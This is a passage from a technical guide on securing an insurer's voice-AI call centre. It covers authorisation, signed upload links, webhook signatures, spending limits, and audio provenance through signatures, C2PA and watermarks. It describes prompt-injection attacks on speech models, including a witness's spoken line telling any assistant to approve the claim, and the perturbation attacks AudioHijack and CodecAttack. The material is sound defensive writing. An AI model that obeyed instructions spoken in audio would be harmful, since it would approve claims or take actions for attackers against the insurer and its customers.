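A gateway is a program that receives every request from outside, checks the caller's identity, permissions and limits, and passes the request to the right service. The speech recogniser and the model can then have only private addresses. The operator also has one place for logs and doesn't have to build a login into each service.

This protects the services only if nobody can bypass the gateway, as was possible through Riva's Triton ports. Trend Micro recommends exposing only the intended endpoints and restricting both Riva and Triton to trusted networks. The call centre can test this by trying to connect to every back-end port from outside and confirming that all attempts fail.

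A gateway often identifies the caller to the back end by adding a line to the request, such as a customer number. An attacker might add the same line to their own request. The gateway should therefore delete any such line that arrives from outside, and the back end should accept connections only from the gateway. *REST Security* also requires every endpoint of a non-public service to perform access control. This duplicates some work but limits the damage from a single mistake in the gateway.

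Twilio's requests still have to reach the network from the internet. Twilio's *Secure webhooks* suggests receiving them on separate servers at the edge of the network, which then forward them to the private network.

### Permissions by role and by customer

The call centre can give each role its own permissions. Customers may add recordings to a claim, claims staff may listen to them, and the partner may add recordings but not read or delete any.

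Checking a user's role doesn't establish which claims that user may add recordings to. Suppose Ana, whose claim is number 4821, changes the number in her app's request to 4822. If the server checks only that she is a customer, it will attach her recording to another person's claim, and the assistant may treat the recording as that person's evidence.

OWASP calls this broken object level authorisation and ranks it first in its 2023 list of risks to programming interfaces, which Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Resource Consumption?* reproduces. Broken function level authorisation, which includes letting customers perform actions meant for staff, ranks fifth. To prevent Ana's trick, the server has to look up the claim's owner on every request and compare it with the logged-in customer. Long random claim numbers are harder to guess, but they still appear in emails and screenshots, so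 they can't replace the check.

### Temporary upload links

Large recordings would put a heavy load on the call centre's server if they all passed through it. Cloud storage companies therefore let a server create a temporary link that a customer's phone can use to send a file straight to storage. The customer doesn't need an account with the storage company.

Amazon Web Services' *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) explains how these links work. The server uses its secret credentials to sign the details of the permitted request, including the action, storage location, file name and expiry time. The storage service checks the signature when the request arrives. If the customer has changed the file name or extended the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. The signature doesn't normally cover the recording, so the service accepts whatever audio the link's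 holder sends.

A link also can't grant permissions that its signer doesn't have. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes the same rule for Azure, where the holder gets only the permissions granted to both the signer and the link. The call centre should therefore sign its links with an account that can only add files to the folder for incoming recordings.

AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* and Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* both give a maximum link lifetime of seven days, which is far too long for a customer who is about to press "send". An AWS link stops working earlier if the credentials behind it expire. AWS considers 60 seconds practical under good conditions, and warns that shorter periods may cause the service to reject valid requests. A customer with a slow connection doesn't necessarily need a link that lasts longer, because AWS checks the time when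 a request begins. A 25 MB upload at one megabit a second takes 200 seconds and should be able to finish after a 60-second link has expired, but if the connection drops, the app will need a new link.

An operator can also set a maximum signature age for the whole storage area, in case a developer mistakenly makes a link last too long. AWS's *Additional guardrails* gives an example that rejects signatures more than 15 minutes old. Such a rule can shorten a link's life but can't extend it.

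**Name and size.** On AWS, a link for a PUT request fixes one exact file name. A POST request comes with a signed policy that, according to AWS's *POST Policy*, can fix the whole name or only its beginning, and can set a minimum and maximum file size. The partner could upload the whole night's batch under one policy that requires each name to begin with the partner's folder. A customer should get an exact name, because anyone holding a policy that fixes only the beginning can keep adding files until the policy expires.

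A size limit in a POST policy has no effect on a PUT link. In *content-length-range doesn't limit file upload*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Fly.io, the developer xanderjakeq describes setting a maximum of 1 MB and then uploading a larger image without an error. The program was still using a PUT link. The mistake is easy to miss unless someone tests with a file over the limit. Even a working limit restricts only the compressed file's size, so the decoder still needs its own limits.

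advancedweb.hu's *How to use S3 POST signed URLs* combines several of these precautions in a short sample program. The server checks that the user may upload, chooses a random file name, sets a maximum size and requires a label with the user's ID. The call centre could use that label to attach each recording to the right customer.

Anyone who obtains a signed link can use it repeatedly until it expires. Links can leak because programs and company proxies often record the addresses they visit, which include the signature. AWS removes signatures from its own storage logs and advises customers to remove them from theirs.

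An upload link can let a thief replace a recording, though not read one. AWS overwrites any existing file that has the same name as the new upload. Suppose the call centre issues a link that lasts an hour. A customer uploads a recording after two minutes, and an employee listens to it after ten. A thief could then upload a crafted recording under the same name before the transcription program reads it. The call centre can prevent this by copying each file to a private folder as soon as it arrives and using only that copy for review and transcription.

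AWS can't limit a link to a single use or cancel one link on its own. To stop a link early, the operator has to withdraw the credentials or permissions behind it, which also stops every other link that depends on them. If links last only a few minutes, it is usually easier to wait for them to expire. The call centre can also restrict the partner's links to the partner's network, but not customers' links, because customers may connect from anywhere.

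Google's storage service creates a separate address for each resumable upload, which can continue after an interruption. Anyone who has that address can send data to it. An operator who keeps the original link secret could overlook the need to protect this address too.

### Signatures on calls and callbacks

The call centre can't recognise Twilio's webhooks and WebSocket connections by their network address, so it has to check the signature on each.

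Signatures of this kind usually rely on HMAC, a calculation that produces a tag from a message and a shared secret key, much like the tags on SRTP packets. The general form is

tag = HMAC(key, timestamp + request)

where the plus sign means joining the two pieces of text. The recipient, who has the same key, makes three checks:

- **Tag.** The recipient computes the tag again and compares it with the one received. A difference means that the sender lacks the key or that somebody altered the request.
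- **Freshness.** The timestamp must be recent, for instance no more than five minutes old. An attacker who has copied an old request can't update its timestamp without invalidating the tag.
- **Reuse.** The recipient remembers each tag for five minutes and rejects a second copy. At two requests a second, that means remembering 600 tags.

Without the reuse check, an attacker could send a copied request again and again until the five minutes ran out.

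Twilio's scheme includes the first check but, as documented, not the other two. To make a signature, Twilio takes the full web address of the webhook, sorts the form fields by name, and appends each name and value to the address without separators. For example, if the address ends in "/call" and the fields are Digits=1234 and CallSid=CA123, the text ends in "/callCallSidCA123Digits1234". Twilio then computes an HMAC of this text, with the customer's account token as the key, and sends the result with the request.

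By default, Twilio's HMAC uses SHA-1, which is no longer safe for many other uses. Twilio argues that the known attacks on SHA-1 don't work against HMAC, and cryptographers generally agree. The newer SHA-256 is available as an option.

The lack of a timestamp matters more, because a copied webhook keeps a valid signature until the operator changes the key. Encryption makes a webhook hard to copy in transit, but copies could still leak from a log or a debugging tool. The call centre can check for reuse by recording each call's identifier and refusing to start a second session for it. Twilio can be set to retry a webhook, so it is safer to answer a duplicate with the original response than to treat every duplicate as an attack.

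The request that opens the WebSocket has no timestamp or form fields, so its signature depends only on the address and the key. If the call centre uses the same address for every call, the documented formula gives the same signature every time, and it works like a fixed password. Using a new, unguessable address for each call changes the signature and lets the server prevent reuse by deleting the address after its first use.

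When Twilio sends data as JSON instead of form fields, it puts a hash of the data in the web address and signs the address. The recipient has to verify the signature and check the data against the hash. An application that checks only the signature would accept a copied request with different data in it.

Small differences in the address can also make genuine requests fail. A gateway may change the address before the application sees it, for example by adding a slash at the end. Classmethod's *A Story About Getting Stuck on Signature Verification for Twilio ConversationRelay WebSocket* (2026) describes a voice agent whose calls kept disconnecting because the program changed the "wss" at the start of the address to another scheme before computing the signature. The sample fix in OSV's advisory on PraisonAI makes a similar change, so it might reject genuine calls too. Developers under pressure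 may respond to such errors by turning off the signature check. Twilio advises them to use its validation library, which also handles the new fields that Twilio sometimes adds without notice.

Using the account token as the signing key is risky because the same token controls the whole Twilio account. Twilio's *Sign webhooks with shared keys* describes how to sign webhooks with a separate key, a feature in public beta as of September 2026. The operator can replace that key without interruption by temporarily accepting both the old and new keys. Each request includes the name of the key that signed it, but Twilio's pages are inconsistent about which header contains the name, so developers should check a real request before relying on it.

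A valid signature shows that Twilio sent the request. It says nothing about whether the caller is really a customer.

### Limits for each caller

OWASP's *API4:2023 Unrestricted Resource Consumption* covers services that don't limit what a client can use. It notes that some requests, such as those for phone calls and biometric checks, cost the operator money each time. Each request to a speech model also costs the operator money.

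The call centre needs several kinds of limit because each misses something. A limit on requests per minute stops a flood of short uploads, but a phone call that lasts all day may count as one request. A limit on simultaneous calls handles that but can still allow a large bill. If a model costs 5 cents a minute, 20 calls that never end would cost

20 × 1,440 minutes × $0.05 = $1,440 a day.

A spending limit caps the bill. Each caller should have a separate limit, because an attacker could otherwise use up the whole company's budget and cut off everyone else. Limits by network address are less reliable, since many honest customers can share one address and an attacker can use many.

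The call centre might start with these settings:

| Route | Proof of identity | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer upload | Login, then a link valid for 5 minutes | Add a recording to the customer's own claim | 5 files a day, 25 MB each |
| Live call | Twilio's signature, which doesn't identify the caller | Ask general questions; changes need approval in the app | One stream per call, 30 minutes |
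| Partner's recordings | Partner's certificate | Add files to the partner's folder | 2,000 files a night and a fixed budget |

Limits also slow down an attacker who is testing recordings on the model. Suppose an attacker plans 200 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If a customer can upload only five files a day, the attacker needs 40 days and has about a 2.5% chance of success on any one day. At 100 uploads a minute, all 200 attempts take two minutes. Attackers who adjust a recording after each reply may need thousands of attempts, which would take years at five a day.

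An attacker with 100 accounts could make the 200 attempts in less than a day, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. An account that requires an insurance policy is fairly expensive to get, while a free transcription website may require only an email address. Limits also do little against attacks like AudioHijack, which computes the recordings on a public model and needs few attempts on the commercial one.

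### What the controls cost

Most of these controls add little delay. Computing an HMAC tag for a short request takes far less than a millisecond, and mutual TLS adds work only when a connection opens. A session token or an upload link requires one extra exchange with the server, which the app can often complete before the customer starts speaking or chooses a file.

Losing anonymous use is a bigger drawback. A witness to a car accident may have a useful recording but no account with the insurer. The call centre could keep a separate form for these witnesses that accepts small files and transcribes them, with no tools available to the model. Anonymous senders would all have to share one low upload limit, so an attacker could use it up and keep real witnesses out. An insurer can probably accept this, because a witness can still ring. A helpline that promises anonymity would have to accept more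 risk.

Managing the keys takes the most ongoing work. The call centre now has a key for its model provider, a signing key for Twilio's webhooks, credentials for upload links and certificates for the partner connection. Somebody has to know where each one is, replace it on time and revoke it if it leaks. Automatic certificate renewal helps, but someone still has to receive the alert when it fails.

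A small company that can't do everything at once should probably start by closing its back-end ports and setting spending limits, since neither requires new keys. It should then test each route with no credentials, expired credentials, and another customer's credentials.

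## Verifying the source and integrity of audio

Access controls can't show whether someone edited a recording before it was uploaded. Suppose the insurance company sends Marek, a claims handler, to interview a witness to a car accident. He records the interview on a company phone, and the company's assistant later summarises it for the claim.

If the company calls this recording "authenticated", it could mean any of four things:

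| Claim | What can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unchanged | A matching hash | The recording may have been false from the start |
| This key holder sent them | A digital signature | The key holder may have signed somebody else's audio |
| This device recorded them | A key that only the device's recording software can use | The microphone may have picked up a loudspeaker |
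| A live person spoke them | A liveness check, or a sensor such as VoxAnchor's radar | The person may have said something hostile |

Even if all four claims are true, the recording may contain an instruction that hijacks the assistant.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits, however long the recording is. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If Marek's office has the right hash, it can tell whether the file it received is the one he recorded. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash can get past this check.

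A digital signature prevents that. Marek's phone holds a private key, and the company has the matching public key. In simplified form, the phone computes

h = SHA-256(recording)

signature = Sign(private key, h + statements about the recording)

where the statements might give the time and the model of phone. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce one. With an HMAC tag, by contrast, both sides hold the same secret, so either could have made it.

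A successful check proves that someone with access to the private key signed this hash and these statements, and that neither has changed since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the check doesn't certify that the statements are true.

A recording no longer matches its signature after routine processing. The hash changes if the company's server reduces the interview from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000, trims the silence at the start, or mixes two channels into one. Hashing the decoded samples instead of the file would help with lossless formats such as FLAC, which preserve every sample exactly, but not with MP3 or Opus, which discard detail. So the company can't tell from a failed check whether an attacker or an ordinary program changed the recording.

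### From the phone to the model

To keep the evidence intact, each service has to check the recording before changing it and then sign what it produced:

1. Marek's phone signs the finished file.
2. The upload server verifies the signature on the exact bytes that arrived, before anything trims or converts them, and stores the original.
3. The converter makes a single-channel copy at 16,000 samples a second. It signs the copy with its own key, together with the original's hash and a description of the change.
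4. The model server verifies the converter's signature and decodes the copy into samples.
5. The application records which file the transcript or summary came from.

After step 3, the model server no longer has direct evidence from Marek's phone. It relies on the converter, and an attacker who controls the converter can sign anything. The company should therefore convert recordings as few times as possible. After step 4, the audio is only a list of numbers with no place for a signature.

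Encrypting the connections doesn't replace these steps. An SRTP packet's authentication tag, for instance, protects the audio only until the next machine decrypts it.

### Content credentials for sound

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its content credentials are stored in a manifest, a signed set of statements about how a file was created and what has happened to it since. A program that edits the file adds a new manifest that refers to the earlier one.

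C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification from May 2025, covers most common audio files. In an MP3, the manifest goes into the type of tag that stores a song's title. In a WAV file, it goes into a block at the end, and in an M4A file, it goes into a block before the audio. C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 had added Ogg Vorbis audio and live video. Opus isn't in the announcement, but messaging apps re-encode voice notes anyway, so an earlier signature would no longer match the audio.

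Live audio is harder to sign because there is no finished file. A sender can sign each short segment, but a signature takes up the same space no matter how short the segment is. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) cites earlier work in which separate manifests added about 5% to video streams below 1.5 megabits a second. On a one-megabit stream, that is 50 kilobits a second, nearly as much as a G.711 phone call uses in one direction. The company's prototype signs segments with temporary session keys and adds only 0.56%. It was built for broadcasting, and in a phone call, every switch and relay would also have to pass the signatures along.

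Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and concluded that the specifications don't achieve their own security goals. An attacker can replace a file's trusted timestamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Manufacturers can leave parts of a file out of the hash, and the team used this to give a phone's photo a false location. An image from a pilot project in Arizona passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The examples are all images, but audio uses the same signing scheme.

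Certificate expiry would be a particular problem for an insurer, which may need a recording in court years later. C2PA advises signers to attach a timestamp and proof that their certificate was valid when they signed, so that checks can still succeed after it expires. The insurer can also record the result of its own check when the file arrives.

A company that signs only its own recordings can avoid some of the other problems too. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests, for example, that an insurer issue certificates to employees through its existing internal system, so that its software doesn't have to trust every camera and app maker. The insurer can then require its servers to check for revoked certificates, which C2PA leaves optional. It also doesn't have to send recordings to an outside service for checking. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) describes a free Google library that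 validates credentials locally and accepts a company's own list of trusted signers.

### Signing at the moment of recording

A signature can reveal only changes made to a recording after it was signed. Han and colleagues note that a compromised recorder can insert forged audio and still sign it validly. *Signing Right Away* (2025) makes the same point about signing software on an untrusted device, since the software can't confirm that the data it receives is genuine. It proposes protecting the whole path from the sensor to the signature in hardware.

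Ordinary computers are poorly suited to verifying the source and integrity of audio. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer's security chip can stop an attacker from copying a cryptographic key but does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. The computer's owner can also alter the recording software. Phones are better suited because they separate apps from one another and can attest that the expected software is running.

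Some products sign audio at capture. Truepic's *Ensure authenticity from the moment of capture* describes a kit for app developers that checks the phone and then signs photos, video and audio. Microsoft's *Content Integrity Capture*, an iPhone app developed with Truepic for newsrooms and political campaigns, also signs audio as it records. Its App Store page showed only seven ratings, averaging 2.1 out of 5. Google's better-known system on the Pixel 10 signs photos. Its most useful feature for audio would be a clock that the phone's owner can't change. According to Google (2025), the clock keeps time offline as long as the phone stays on, so the phone can sign timestamps without a connection.

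More devices may start to offer users provenance data. Young and colleagues report that a California law will require makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state to do this from 2028.

Signing at capture would help protect speech models from attacks like AudioHijack and CodecAttack, which alter a recording's samples by computation. If an attacker altered Marek's interview this way after his phone had signed it, the signature check would fail. To get the altered sound into a validly signed file, the attacker would have to play it to the phone's microphone. Many perturbations wouldn't survive being played and recorded, though a spoken instruction would.

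### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the sound itself, so it can survive when a platform removes the manifest. AudioSeal and WavMark, two widely tested methods, carry only 16 bits, which is far too little for a signature and allows just 65,536 different values. If the insurer's partner sends 2,000 recordings a night and each gets its own number, the numbers will run out on the 33rd night. A practical system would have to spread a longer number over several marks and use it to look up the manifest in a database.

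*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured how often detectors still found the mark after compression:

| Codec | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 100% | 97% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits a second | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, a neural codec, at three settings | 55–91% | 0% |
| TiCodec, another neural codec | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary compression is therefore a much smaller problem for watermarks than for signatures, but neural codecs can erase the mark when they rebuild the sound. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) also found that AudioSeal puts most of its signal below about 2 kHz, a range that survives conversion to the telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second and back.

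Trimming a recording can damage a watermark more than compression does. *CRAW* (2026) scored detectors from 0 to 1, with missed watermarks and false alarms lowering the score. After a cut at the front, AudioSeal scored 0.10 and WavMark 0.01, while an older method, TimbreWatermark, scored 0.99. After a cut in the middle, AudioSeal scored 0.995. A program that removes the silence before a voicemail could destroy one watermark and leave another intact. Operators should therefore test a watermark on their own processing steps before relying on it.

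False alarm rates also vary between watermarks. The speech generator Chatterbox adds a watermark called Perth to its output by default, according to *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026). In the tests of watermarks as soft bindings, Perth's detector flagged 4.3% of unmarked clips, which would mean about 430 false alarms among 10,000 genuine recordings.

Watermarks are also weak evidence of integrity, because a mark that survives compression may also survive an attacker's changes. Finding one in Marek's interview would suggest where the recording came from, but someone could have added a passage since. Young and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can remove marks with little loss of quality, and may be able to copy a mark from one recording to another. They have high confidence only when the mark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the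 file exactly. If a company converts the file before this check, the hash will not match.

### What a missing credential means

Most recordings have no credentials. Hanna reports that nearly 40 Google products have produced tens of billions of files with credentials, including audio, but gives no separate figure for audio. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but this is also little indication of how much speech is signed. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack any usable mark until the standard spreads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding and most upload paths remove the manifest, so even a signed recording may arrive without it.

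Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 recordings, 10 of them hostile, and no attacker ever manages to get a valid signature. If 1% of the honest recordings are signed, 9,890 honest ones are not. The chance that an unsigned recording is hostile is then

10 ÷ (9,890 + 10) ≈ 0.10%,

almost exactly what it was before anyone checked. If 95% of honest recordings were signed, only about 500 would lack a signature, and the chance would rise to

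10 ÷ (500 + 10) ≈ 2%.

Even then, about 98% of the unsigned recordings would be harmless. Rejecting them all would shut out people with older phones and witnesses who sent their recordings through a messaging app. The insurer could reasonably reject unsigned files from its own staff's phones, because it controls those phones and knows their recordings should be signed.

### Four hard cases

If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into Marek's phone, the recording's signature is still valid because the phone did record that sound. The developers of ProofCapture, a forthcoming recording app, acknowledge that it will sign AI-generated audio played into the microphone like any other sound. A liveness check might detect that the sound came from a loudspeaker.

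Replaying a recording was the first documented attack on voice authentication, in the 1990s, according to Kamel and colleagues. A signature doesn't prevent replay, because an old file still matches its signature. For a new interview, the signed statements can include a fresh random number from the company's server, as in attestation. This can't work for a recording that a witness made before contacting the insurer, so the insurer has to rely on the signed time.

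An attacker may instead remove the old manifest and sign the recording as new. C2PA suggests searching a database for similar recordings, which may reveal an earlier manifest for the same sound. The search works only if someone stored the original manifest in that database.

Anyone who steals the key from Marek's phone can sign forged interviews that pass every check until the company notices and revokes the certificate. An attacker can sometimes get a device to sign a forgery without copying its key. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still marked the signature as valid and another marked it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

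*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a unique key for each camera, microphone or phone. The insurer could then cancel Marek's key without affecting his colleagues, and would still have its own record of the files he sent before the theft. On private phones, however, a unique key could link all of a person's recordings, which might expose a journalist's source.

**An honestly signed recording with a hostile passage.** Suppose the witness says in the interview that any assistant processing the recording should approve the claim. A live person spoke the words, the microphone on Marek's phone picked them up, the phone signed the recording, and the bytes haven't changed since. The signature would help the company trace the passage to this interview, but it gives the model no reason to ignore the passage. If the company had relaxed its rules for signed recordings, the signature would have made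 the attack easier.

### Passing a source label along with the audio

The results of these checks are useful only if later programs receive them. The upload server can attach a source label, a short record of what it established about the recording, and the application can apply stricter rules to audio of unknown origin. The insurer might use these labels:

| Label | What the server established | What the assistant may do |
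|---|---|---|
| Company phone | Valid signature with a fresh random number | Summarise, and add notes to the claim |
| Customer account | Valid login, but no usable signature | Summarise, and suggest notes for staff to approve |
| Unknown | No reliable information about the source | Fill in a fixed form, with no tools |
| Mismatch | A manifest that doesn't match the file | Nothing until an employee has reviewed it |

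None of the labels allows the assistant to approve a claim or make a payment, because even the best one gives no information about the content. An employee has to review a mismatch, since an ordinary editing program may have caused it.

Young and colleagues worked out a similar but more detailed scheme for media that its maker has signed, watermarked and fingerprinted. A fingerprint here is a number that stays roughly the same after small changes to the file, so it helps find near-copies. They identified 60 combinations of results from the three checks and sorted them into five outcomes, from "invalid" to "media validates". Only 20 combinations gave high confidence that the file was the one its maker had signed. They advise showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the rest for investigators. An assistant should be at least as cautious and treat audio as being of unknown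 origin if the only evidence is a watermark or a similar fingerprint.

The label has to stay with everything made from the recording. If the assistant summarizes Marek's interview together with an anonymous voicemail, the summary should get the voicemail's label, because a single hostile passage can affect the whole text.

The server must also set the label and ignore any that the sender supplies. It should pass the label in a separate field, outside the model's prompt, so that the application can enforce it. Where several services handle the file, the server can sign the label together with the file's hash, so that nobody can move a label from a good recording to a bad one.

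The manifest needs similar caution because it can contain free text, such as a title or copyright notice. C2PA warns that this text may carry malicious code, and it could also carry instructions for a language model. The model should therefore receive only the label, in fixed wording, and no text from the manifest.

It is unclear whether any deployed speech system passes verification results to its model in this way. Google's limits on Gemini's tools follow the same principle, but they don't depend on signatures or watermarks in audio. C2PA's guidance describes a hypothetical broadcaster that preserves provenance when files pass through older equipment. The broadcaster adds a watermark before the manifest is lost, uses the watermark to recover the manifest, and records the gap in a new one. This preserves a file's history for viewers but doesn't change what any program may do with the file.

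Operators can use labels before signed recordings become common. The insurer's application can already identify whether a file came from an employee, a customer's account or the voicemail system, and it can apply stricter rules to voicemails on that basis alone.
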